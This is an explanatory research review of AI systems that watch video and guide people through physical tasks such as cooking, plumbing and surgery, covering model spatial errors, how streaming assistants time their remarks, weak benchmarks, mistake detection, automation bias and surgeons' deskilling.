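Newer models are better, though not reliably so. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, showed ten models pictures of numbered blocks on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the largest block from the director's view. When the director says "move the largest block", the right choice is the largest block the director can see. GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden one in only 2 of 800 replies, and five of the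 six other GPT models in the main comparison chose it at most 7% of the time. But when the researchers first asked which blocks the director could see, all six chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. After answering about the director's view, they probably took the request to move a block as a question about their own view. When told that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks, and so can't mean them, these six models chose the hidden block in at most 7.9% of replies. Even then they picked the right block in only 53% to 96% of replies, mostly because they took "largest" to mean the visible block with the largest number painted on it. A designer who makes an assistant work out what the user can see before each instruction should test it with and without that step.

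Other tests from autumn 2026 are harder. In *Same Space or Not* (2026), models get four photos of a scene and have to find the one that contradicts the others. People scored 83.3%, and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%. Astra was good at spotting that two objects had swapped places (92%), but poor at spotting that an object had moved (27%) or turned (7%). In maintenance, an example of a turned object is a flange refitted one bolt hole round from its original position.

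A model can also score well and still contradict itself. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested an older open model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, on the relative positions of objects in photos. It answered 89% of the questions correctly, but only 81% correctly both as first asked and with the two objects reversed. Asking an assistant both questions is a simple way to catch some of its errors.

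How well an assistant handles words such as "left" and "behind" depends heavily on where the camera is. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports that Astra could follow directions relative to landmarks, such as "left of", "between" and "behind", through simulated buildings, but there the camera and the traveller share a viewpoint. *4MT-VLM* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reasoned competently from the camera's position but failed from someone else's. When the camera is on the user's head, its left is the user's left, so a model's tendency to judge directions from the camera's position does little harm. The same tendency can send the user to the wrong side when the image comes from a phone on a stand or a drawing in a manual. One remedy is to mark the user's viewpoint on the image. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to draw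 a person's own front, left and up directions onto the image before answering, which improved their accuracy.

### Left and right in medical images

Medical images add another difficulty because models have learned where organs usually are. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated and flipped CT slices and asked four models questions such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. All four, including GPT-4o, scored about 50%, no better than guessing. On left-right questions, about 76% of GPT-4o's answers matched normal anatomy, regardless of what the image showed. Marking the two organs with letters raised its overall score to only about 60%, but when the questions also referred to the organs only by letter, it scored above 85%. Naming the organs apparently led the model to answer based on typical anatomy instead of the image. That is dangerous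 when a patient's organs are not in the usual places, which is also when a surgeon most needs the check.

Results on later models vary widely. In runs from July 2026, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked models to draw a box around organs named by side, such as the left kidney. Out of 56 boxes, GPT-5.1 put 42 in the wrong half of the image, Gemini-3-Flash 18, Gemini-2.5-Pro three and GPT-5.5 none. GPT-5.5's result is encouraging, but a model that made this error one time in twenty could also get all 56 right by chance. GPT-5.5's boxes were also imprecise, with an average IoU of 0.24 across all the organs in the test, compared with 0.10 for a box fixed in the middle of every image.

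Chen and colleagues then cropped the images to the correct organ. They expected this to help, but GPT-5.5's accuracy on yes/no and one-word questions about anatomy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. The researchers think the crop removed surroundings that the models needed, including the parts of an image that show which side of the body is which. A close-up photo of a bolt may leave out the same kind of information.

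## How the assistant watches the work and spots mistakes

In the Lego experiments, directors who could see the workspace often corrected a builder before the builder had placed the block. Software that follows live video, which researchers call a streaming assistant, could in principle do the same for someone with a spanner on the wrong nut. It has to judge each moment without knowing what comes next.

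### What goes into each decision

Every few seconds, the software sends the latest video and the dialogue so far to a vision-language model. Many systems add a task model, which records the steps, the order they can be done in and which ones the user has finished. The vision-language model then stays silent, gives the next instruction, confirms that a step is complete or corrects a mistake.

The stretch of video is short, partly because long video takes a lot of computation to process. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) gives its models 10 seconds, and *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its models 60. Suppose the user under the sink closes a valve, spends two minutes clearing out the cupboard and then picks up a spanner. By then, neither window includes the valve being closed. The software's only record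 of it is in the dialogue ("good, that's off") or the task model. If either wrongly records the cold valve as closed, a video of the spanner won't reveal the mistake.

*PROVIA* (2026) keeps two records, one of what the person did, including mistakes, and one of the progress that the procedure accepts. If someone replacing a cold hose closes the hot valve, they have changed the state of the plumbing without getting closer to finishing, and the software has to judge later steps against that new state. *ProcAgent* (2026) records a step silently when the video confirms it and the task model allows it. If only one of these conditions holds, the user decides. That helps when the user knows something the software doesn't, but a user who wrongly believes they have the right valve may overrule a correct warning.

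An assistant often needs to stay silent. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of human instructors who guided people remotely through a head-mounted camera. In one set, users had read the recipe beforehand, and the instructors said nothing after 70% of completed steps and gave guidance the user needed after only 13%. In the other set, users depended on the instructor for each step, and the instructors gave needed guidance after 66% of completed steps. A rule such as "when a step ends, announce the next one" would therefore suit some users and annoy others.

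### What GuideMe measured

GuideMe tests whether a model can instruct, watch and correct a user over a whole task. It contains 2,458 videos (223.7 hours) of cooking, handling objects, everyday tasks and fitness exercises, with 47,775 interactions between user and assistant. Liu and colleagues created these interactions from existing recordings in which annotators had labelled each action as correct, wrong or a correction. A language model wrote what an assistant should have said at the start and end of each action, so the dialogue is plausible but does not record what good coaches actually said.

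They tested models on 473 of the videos. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, four open Qwen models from Alibaba, and four open models built for streaming video. In the standard test, a model had to respond at every moment when the assistant speaks in the script, and at a sample of moments when the assistant is silent.

One measure, the matching score, pairs the model's remarks with scripted ones by timing and meaning. Suppose the script has 10 remarks, the model makes 20, and the similarities of the matched pairs add up to 6. Precision is then 6/20, or 0.3, recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and the matching score, their harmonic mean, is 0.4, which GuideMe would show as 40. Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.0 on routine instructions, 33.8 on pointing out errors and 34.3 on explaining how to fix them. Doubao scored 49.6, 41.9 and 42.7 on the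 same three tasks. A separate language model graded the content of Gemini 3 Pro's responses at 33.0 for instructions and 20.2 for errors.

The other main measure sorts every test moment into four groups: the model was rightly silent, spoke when it should have been silent, was silent when it should have spoken, or spoke when it should have. For Gemini 3 Pro the four shares are 17.5, 19.0, 22.0 and 41.5, which add up to 100. Liu and colleagues conclude that it misses 22% of the interventions users need, but 22.0 is its share of all test moments, including those that called for silence. Only 63.5 of every 100 moments called for speech, so Gemini 3 Pro missed about 35% of them. (The figures for most other models imply that about 56 in 100 moments called for speech, which would make it 39%.)

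Recalculated with the right denominators, the results look like this:

| Model | Silent when it should have spoken | Spoke when it should have been silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% |
| Dispider (streaming model) | almost 100% | 0% |

No model is good at both. Even the first column overstates their ability, because any remark at a speaking moment counts as a response, whatever its content. In one video of someone making a pizza in a mug, the script has the assistant interrupt to warn the user to use a clean, dry measuring spoon. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead praised the user and moved on to the baking soda, and this still counts as speaking at the right time.

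The standard test also helps the models by giving them the scripted dialogue as their history, as if they had said the right thing at every earlier point. A real product has only its own earlier words. Liu and colleagues came closest to real use when they gave the models their own earlier words on a sample of 100 videos. The share of moments calling for speech that Doubao missed rose from 11% to 88%. GPT-5.2's miss rate rose from 30% to 75%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 37% to 63%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes building up in the dialogue. The models may also have copied their own silence, since a history with few remarks makes another silence look normal.

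### Scores that a timer can match

It is also unclear how much the scores on such tests depend on watching the video. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) tested a rule that uses no video and simply raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step finished at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, a benchmark of coached physical tasks, the rule had an F1 of 0.373 for spotting mistakes, a score that combines the share of real mistakes caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The best published result from a model that watches the video was 0.27.

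The timer does well because the scoring accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the annotated mistake, and annotators tend to mark mistakes at the end of a step. It would still be a very poor assistant, since it confirmed none of the correctly done steps in time. On GuideMe's measures of when to speak, Chen found that blind timing rules could match all 13 results in the main table, and that never speaking matched or beat 11 of them. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the models use the video.

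To fix this, Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, each taken equally long after a step began, with one step finished and the other unfinished. Because the elapsed time is the same, the model has to rely on what the recording shows. On new pairs, the trained model identified the finished step 90–92% of the time, compared with 66% for an untrained model and 50% for guessing. Mistakes were evidently harder to detect: the trained model scored 75–77%, compared with 59% for the untrained one.

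Several newer models have come out since the ones in GuideMe. Chen tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the only untrained model to beat the blind rules on Ego-MC-Bench, though on a second benchmark it raised false alarms in 53% of the steps without a mistake. Lee and colleagues measured how well models choose between speaking and silence as a user moves from step to step, on a scale where a coin toss would score about 50. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 59, GPT-5.4 mini 51 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 23. Four small Qwen models that the team had trained on guidance scored 71–72. But on another group's benchmark the trained models scored 60–63 and Gemini 65, so some of their lead on the first test probably came from training on similar data. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models tested are the smaller, faster ones in their families, and larger ones such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

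### Matching the interruption to the error

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) began *RegulAR* by giving six people a headset with static instructions and a chatbot. Participants asked "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?" but rarely wanted to know the next step.

The team then built RegulAR, a headset assistant that uses a dependency graph, a map of which steps must come before others, to answer those questions. GPT-5 draws the graph from written instructions and adds the visible signs that an action is under way or complete. On ten sets of instructions, an average of about 5% of the actions and 3% of the dependencies were wrong. While the user works, a fast Gemini model checks recent video frames every five seconds to judge which action the user is doing and whether it is going well.

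With the graph, RegulAR can tell a harmless change of order from a missed step. It reports an omission when the user starts a step before completing its prerequisites. In the team's user study, it found 16 of 21 omissions and falsely reported 5 others. A comparison system with the same model but no graph found 12 of 18 and falsely reported 45, mostly because it mistook unfamiliar orders for skipped steps.

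RegulAR then estimates how much an error matters. Each affected action gets an importance between 0 and 1, which is the average of two fractions:

- the number of later actions that depend on it, divided by the largest such number for any action in the task
- the number of actions on the longest path from it to the end, divided by the length of the longest such path in the task

Each action's score, r, is its importance multiplied by a risk value. The total impact is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, with one bracket for each affected action. Suppose a user has skipped two prerequisites. One has fractions of 0.8 and 0.6, so its importance is 0.7, and with a risk of 0.5 it scores 0.35. The other scores 0.2. The impact is 1 − 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.48. As the impact rises, the display in front of the user becomes more solid, in three levels. When one participant stirred eggs with a spoon instead of a fork, RegulAR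 only suggested that a fork would mix in more air. When another added cocoa powder, it told them to start again from cracking the eggs.

That is a sensible way to avoid nagging, but the formula measures an error's place in the procedure more than the harm it could do. No later actions depend on the last action in a ten-step chain, and only one action is left on the path, so its importance is 0.05 even at maximum risk. In plumbing, the last action is turning the water back on. An error there would get a faint display unless the model also classified it as undoing earlier steps.

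In the user study, 12 people made microwave scrambled eggs and scented candles, doing one task with RegulAR and the other with the comparison system. The researchers had put out misleading ingredients, such as cocoa powder where the recipe needed pepper. On a seven-point scale, participants rated RegulAR's help in recognising errors at 6.08 and the other system's at 4.00, and ten said they would choose RegulAR in future. They rated the two systems about equally disruptive. But six participants noticed delays, and some warnings came too late. A system that looks every five seconds can easily be five seconds late even before any network delay, and Li and colleagues consider that too late to help. The study was also small, and it measured how well supported people felt more than how well they recovered from errors.

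In the study's most telling error, the comparison system lost track of what one participant had done and kept telling them to add milk they had already added. The participant followed the instructions correctly, and the egg mixture became too thin.

### Spotting slips as they happen

Mistakes are much easier to detect with the whole recording. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) reports that vision-language models with no special training do surprisingly well when given the full video and a description of the task. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) studies the harder problem of judging from only the video so far. A model with no special training labelled 88.7% of the segments in the paper's cooking videos correctly. As with GoNoGoNet's pixels, accuracy is misleading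 because 621 of the 694 segments contained no error. The model's F1, which also accounted for the timing of each segment, was 8.9%.

Feldman and colleagues then trained two systems. One names the step, then finds when it began and ended, and then judges how well the user did it, while the other does all three at once. Both recognised the steps well, with F1 scores above 92%, and both caught most modifications, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon.

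Slips were harder to detect. Feldman and colleagues define a slip as an action that fails to achieve its purpose and needs repair, whatever the person intended, which is broader than Reason's definition. Their standard example is pouring water into an empty bowl instead of the one with the oats. In this report's terms, that is a target error, because the pouring itself may be perfect. The staged system found 6 of the 19 slips in the test videos, and 7 of its 13 slip reports were wrong. The combined system found 11, and 9 of its 20 reports were wrong.

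The staged system did worse at least partly because errors from its earlier stages carried over into later ones. To spot a mistake when a user pours water into a bowl, the software has to know which instruction the user is attempting. If it gets that wrong, it checks the pouring against the wrong instruction or looks at the wrong few seconds of video. When the earlier stages were right, the staged system's F1 for slips rose from 37.5% to 54.5%, close to the combined system's 56.4%. Nineteen slips are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the test replayed recordings of five cooking tasks, so no user could react to an alarm.

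Even the better system judges an action only once it is complete. The user can still save the oats at that point, but a surgeon cutting a duct or an electrician cutting a cable would get the warning after the cut. Omissions take longer to detect because a step that the user hasn't done yet may be the next one, so Feldman and colleagues decide which steps are missing only when the video ends. RegulAR can use its graph to report a missing washer when the user starts the step that needs it, if the graph includes that dependency.

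### What the camera cannot see

Some errors can't be seen. A nut tightened to half its proper torque looks the same as one at full torque. An electrical pin can sit flush in its connector even though its locking tab hasn't caught, which a gentle tug would reveal but a photo would not. Ye and colleagues mention temperature as another hidden state, and they suggest adding other sensors. A wrench that records torque would be one example.

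Other things would be visible if nothing blocked the camera. *From Instructions to Assistance* (Toschi, Brunello and colleagues, 2026), which matched videos of people building IKEA furniture to the printed manuals, reports that views from the user's head suffer from blocked sight lines, sudden changes of scene and poor detail. The user's fingers often cover the part just as they turn or cut it, which is when a clear view matters most. Feldman's and Ye's systems also take only one frame per second, and snipping a wire can take less time than that. The software may get one picture of the cutters beside two wires, and the next picture may show a wire already cut.

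Models also misread things that are in plain view. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

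The 73% isn't an estimate of how often a camera-based assistant would go wrong, because the questions use still pictures and the researchers kept only those based on earlier questions that at least one of five models had failed. The drop in consistency may matter more for guidance. A streaming assistant has to answer nearly the same question about nearly the same picture again and again, and one wrong "yes, that's closed" is enough to move the user on to the next step.

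### Missed errors and false alarms

Any detector that estimates the probability of error at each moment needs a threshold for speaking up. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but interrupts more good work. The GuideMe table shows roughly this tradeoff, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which talks almost constantly, to Dispider, which hardly ever speaks. Unlike moving the threshold, better training can reduce both missed errors and needless interruptions.

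False alarms add up because the software checks so often. Chen's training on paired moments cut the share of checks that raised a false alarm from 18% to 7%. In Toschi and colleagues' furniture videos, a step lasts about 21 seconds on average, which allows four checks at five-second intervals. If each check had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, about 25% of correct steps would contain at least one. An average piece of furniture takes 23 steps, so someone who built it perfectly would hear about six steps wrongly criticised, or about 13 at the 18% rate. Real errors are much rarer than correct actions in most work, which raises the proportion of alarms that are false, and people soon stop listening.

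One way to choose the threshold is to start from how many false alarms users will tolerate. PROVIA does this with a false-alarm budget, a limit that the researchers set using separate practice videos. But the budget should depend on the step. A false alarm wastes a few seconds whether it is about a picture hook or a gas valve, but a missed error on the valve could be fatal. A system that uses the same threshold for both will either raise too many false alarms about the hook or miss too many errors on the valve.

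Waiting also reduces false alarms, because the evidence gets better as the action unfolds. Zhao and colleagues therefore mark two times for each unprompted remark by an instructor: when the first signs of a problem appear, and when there is enough evidence to be sure. People who rated the timing of such remarks preferred the later point. That is a good rule for mistakes the user can undo, but before an act that can't be undone, the software may have to speak at the first signs, when the only evidence is, for example, a hand moving towards one of two identical valves.

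## What people do with good and bad guidance

An IoU of 0.7 or a low false alarm rate describes only the software. The effect on a patient or a machine depends on the user, who may see more with the system's help or make a mistake by following it.

### Surgeons watching with an overlay

The best evidence of benefit so far comes from a randomised experiment with recordings of real injuries. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) showed 150 surgeons five two- to three-minute clips of keyhole bowel operations. The operating surgeon had damaged a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder, in two clips and the pancreas in another, while the other two clips contained no injury. Half of the participants watched plain video, and the rest watched the same video with the ureter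 or pancreas coloured in by EUREKA, a commercial recognition system from the Tokyo company Anaut. Participants clicked when they thought an injury had happened and chose the type from a list, or reported it at the end of the clip.

| Clip | Correct with the overlay | Correct with plain video |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter injury, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Ureter injury, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% |
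| Pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| No injury, near the ureter | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| No injury, near the pancreas | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The gains for the ureter are large, but the gain for the pancreas could easily be chance. The overlay didn't lead surgeons to falsely report more injuries. In the routine operation, the surgeon had missed the damage, and the patient's doctors discovered it two days later. Even with the overlay, 60% of the participants missed it too.

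Most participants who recognised a ureter injury did so late. Ryu and colleagues marked the 10 to 18 seconds in which each injury occurred. In the routine operation, 20.0% of the overlay group identified the injury within that window, against 5.3% of the others, and the figures for the difficult operation were similar. Those who recognised it later probably inferred it from what followed, such as the urine that began to leak, in the routine operation, from a stretch of ureter that the overlay hadn't coloured. The instructions told participants to click once an injury had happened, not when they feared one. The experiment therefore measured how well surgeons notice damage, which matters because they can often repair it in the same operation, but not how well they avoid it.

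Surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery gained most. Their recognition rate rose from 26.5% to 50.0% in the routine operation and from 24.5% to 54.2% in the difficult one. The 53 certified surgeons showed smaller gains that could be due to chance, and on the pancreas clip they did worse with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%). Ryu and colleagues wonder whether the colour distracts experienced surgeons from their usual way of searching, but they call this speculative, and a group of 53 is too small to settle it.

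Nobody in the experiment was operating, and only three clips contained an injury. The team didn't include any deliberately wrong overlays, so the results can't show what surgeons do when an overlay colours the wrong tube. One author works for Anaut but took no part in the analysis.

Other on-screen experiments had similar results. In *AI Enhanced Surgeons’ Faster Responses To Intraoperative Bleeding In Laparoscopic Surgery*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 77 surgeons click on bleeding points in 20 video clips. Those who saw AI-drawn boxes around the bleeding took 2.31 seconds on average and found 18 bleeding points, compared with 3.13 seconds and 15 points for the rest. One of these authors also works for a technology company. The Keio team tested its alert zone on trainee surgeons, who chose where to make the first cut beside a gallbladder. Cosma and colleagues report that the share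 of safe choices rose from 58% to 90%.

In one experiment, an overlay changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and judges rated 70% of the changes as safer. That is a good result on balance, but about 8 in every 100 answers changed without being rated safer.

### Gallbladders and the Toronto trial

Few systems have reached an operating theatre. Of the 39 reports on gallbladder surgery that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 described offline tests that used only material from the software's own development. Eight used data from other hospitals or a later period, six described trials during live operations, and one followed a system in routine use. That last study covered three hospitals, where 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores for a safety step called the critical view of safety. It had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

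To reach the critical view, a surgeon clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the area where the duct and artery run, frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and checks that only two structures enter the gallbladder. The surgeon should clip and cut only after that. Researchers like to measure this step partly because the injury it prevents, major bile duct injury, is rare, occurring in roughly 0.15–0.36% of operations. If a system halved the rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, a trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is therefore unsurprising that none of the 39 reports showed fewer injuries.

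A randomised trial in Toronto is using the critical view as its main outcome. According to TrialX, it will involve 10 surgeons or trainee fellows and 50 patients at two hospitals. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* says surgeons in the AI group see GoNoGoNet's green and red zones laid over the live video on a monitor, with written feedback from a second network, DeepCVS, on whether they have met each of the three conditions for the critical view. ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the registry entry gives a start date of 17 September 2025 and a target of 70 participants. Decentrialz's copy, last updated on 13 January 2026, listed the trial as still recruiting. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to mid-August 2026 and found no randomised comparison of operations with and without AI that measured clinical outcomes.

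The trial will be valuable because it takes place in live operations, with the bleeding, smoke and pressure that video experiments leave out. But it assigns surgeons to the groups, and with only ten of them, one unusually careful surgeon could shift the result. In an earlier test, DeepCVS scored 71.4% on the three conditions, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, so surgeons in the trial will probably see some wrong feedback. How they respond to it may be as informative as the main outcome.

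### Coaching a novice's hands

Ultrasound is a good test of guidance because the image depends on how someone holds the probe. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) gave eight nurses with no ultrasound experience software that gave instructions for moving the probe to get a good view of the heart. Each nurse scanned 30 patients. In 98.8% of the 240 scans, cardiologists could judge the size and pumping function of the left ventricle, the heart's main chamber. These conditions are close to ideal for guidance because a badly angled probe does no harm and the software can detect from the image whether its last instruction worked.

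AI that interprets ultrasound scans can't count on getting good images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients and then recommended whether to take a biopsy. Their accuracy was 69.8% before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% after. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. Five patients are too few to say much about the software, but the experiment does show that its accuracy depends on how well the user scans.

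There is less evidence on help with whole tasks. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a headset assistant that tracked the user's steps and talked them through the work. Twelve university students made tea, followed two simple recipes and applied a tourniquet. Each student did each task three times: with the assistant, with paper instructions, and with only a short description of the goal.

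On first attempts, students succeeded 70% of the time with the assistant, 29% with paper and 20% unaided. They took longer with the assistant, averaging 187 seconds against 144 with paper and 106 unaided. The assistant hardly changed the share of steps that contained an error (16% against 18% with paper). It may have prevented the errors that ruin a task while leaving the minor ones, but the three conditions shared only 48 first attempts, so the gap in success may be partly due to chance. Students who had started with the assistant later succeeded 67% of the time unaided, so they had evidently learned something, though practice alone would account for part of the improvement.

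The assistant evidently helped the students, even though they rated the relevance of its answers at 2.67 out of 5.

### When the guidance is wrong

All of these experiments gave people guidance that was meant to be right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, becomes visible when the guidance is wrong. A user with this bias may follow an instruction to close the wrong valve, or miss a leak because the system didn't flag it.

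*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes the clearest example, an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy was 82.3% when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These radiologists had the image in front of them and could read it well enough without help, but a wrong suggestion still changed what most of them reported.

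Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included this skill. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points.

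Surgeons can also be misled, at least when judging written answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers to complex heart cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so they had at first accepted plausible but wrong reasoning more often than they had rejected good reasoning.

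All three studies tested judgement, and none had anyone cut or loosen anything. Experiments in which people's hands follow plainly wrong AI guidance are hard to find, and Cosma and colleagues list recovery from deliberately chosen model failures among the things that future live studies should measure. Applying the three studies' results to guided hands is therefore an inference. The effect could be smaller, because people working with their hands get feedback that a radiologist doesn't, such as a bolt that won't turn or tissue that feels wrong. It could also be larger, because a diagnosis can usually wait for a second look, whereas someone holding a spanner and a torch is unlikely to stop and look anything up. The RegulAR participant who kept adding milk on the comparison system's instructions is at least one case of someone physically following a wrong instruction, but it arose by accident.

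The nearest planned experiment is a small pilot by Nelson, Kas and colleagues, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*. Twenty-four young adults with no surgical training used a mouse and keyboard to steer a simulated keyhole camera until a target was fully in view. One group had no help, another had an extra outside view of the workspace, and a third had a guide showing where to move the mouse and which keys to press. The researchers built errors into both kinds of help by rotating the system's estimate of the target, usually by up to 15 degrees but occasionally by much more. However, the main screen showed whether the whole target was in view, so anyone the guide misled could see that they hadn't finished. The study was also mostly about learning, and the researchers did not report how people reacted to individual errors.

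### Missing what the overlay doesn't mark

Correct guidance can also cause harm. People who concentrate on one thing often fail to notice something else in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a well-known demonstration, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball video didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on whether augmented views make this worse for surgeons.

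In a 2013 study, Dixon and colleagues asked ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Some saw an ordinary picture, and others saw it with outlines of the arteries and optic nerves drawn over it. The researchers had left a screw in the model and draped the optic nerve into the sinus, a dangerous position. At least one of these was noticed by 12 of the 17 people with the ordinary picture but only 1 of the 15 with the outlines, although the second group steered more accurately. Marcus and colleagues later had medical students and junior doctors look for an aneurysm in a model head that also contained a surgical clip. Nine out of ten noticed the clip without image guidance, compared with two to four out of ten with each of three overlays. Only four out of ten noticed it when the guidance was on a separate screen, so drawing on the main picture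 can't be the only reason people missed it.

Another experiment by Dixon's group compared an overlay with navigation information on a separate monitor. Eight of the 25 people using the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 using the separate monitor. Hardly anyone in either group noticed the misplaced nerve.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues did not find that an overlay made people miss more. They showed 73 surgeons and trainees a video of an operation with a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. About a quarter noticed the swab and about 90% noticed the suture, with or without an overlay. But participants who also had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab far less often (8%) than those who only watched (47%). Hughes-Hallett and colleagues argue that the earlier guidance systems made people miss things by giving them more to do, such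 as keeping a tracked probe in the camera's line of sight.

Hults and colleagues object to most of this work. Three of the four experiments hid two objects, so anyone who found one had reason to look for another. Some papers don't make clear which question determined whether someone had noticed an object, and the groups were small. These problems make it hard to say whether inattentional blindness in the strict sense caused the misses. They matter less for the patient, who is at risk when a surgeon misses a misplaced nerve for any reason.

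This is also the gap in the EUREKA experiment. Every injury in its clips was to the organ that the overlay coloured, so if the colour drew surgeons' eyes to the ureter, the experiment could only show the benefit. A clip that highlighted the ureter while a vessel bled in the corner might have given the opposite result.

### Skill when the system is off

Users may also get worse at the work itself. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw boxes around suspected growths on the live video.

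*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used data from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the study could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using it on other days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the system was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

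Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. More seriously, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed at these centres that winter could have contributed. For more than a third of the patients, the records didn't give the reason for the examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, at about 0.06, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters in the same journal, call their work hypothesis-generating.

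In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether "deskilling" fits. They argue that doctors with a reliable detector may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong, and they propose scheduled practice without the AI.

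A larger trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The rates before and after were not reliably different once adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' rates were 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year Japanese study, likewise calls the evidence reassuring.

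The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas their own doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who got used to waiting for the AI's box on Monday may still half wait for it on Tuesday, but lose the habit after a few weeks without it. If so, the riskiest arrangement would be a single headset that is only sometimes available, which is what many hospitals and workshops will have.

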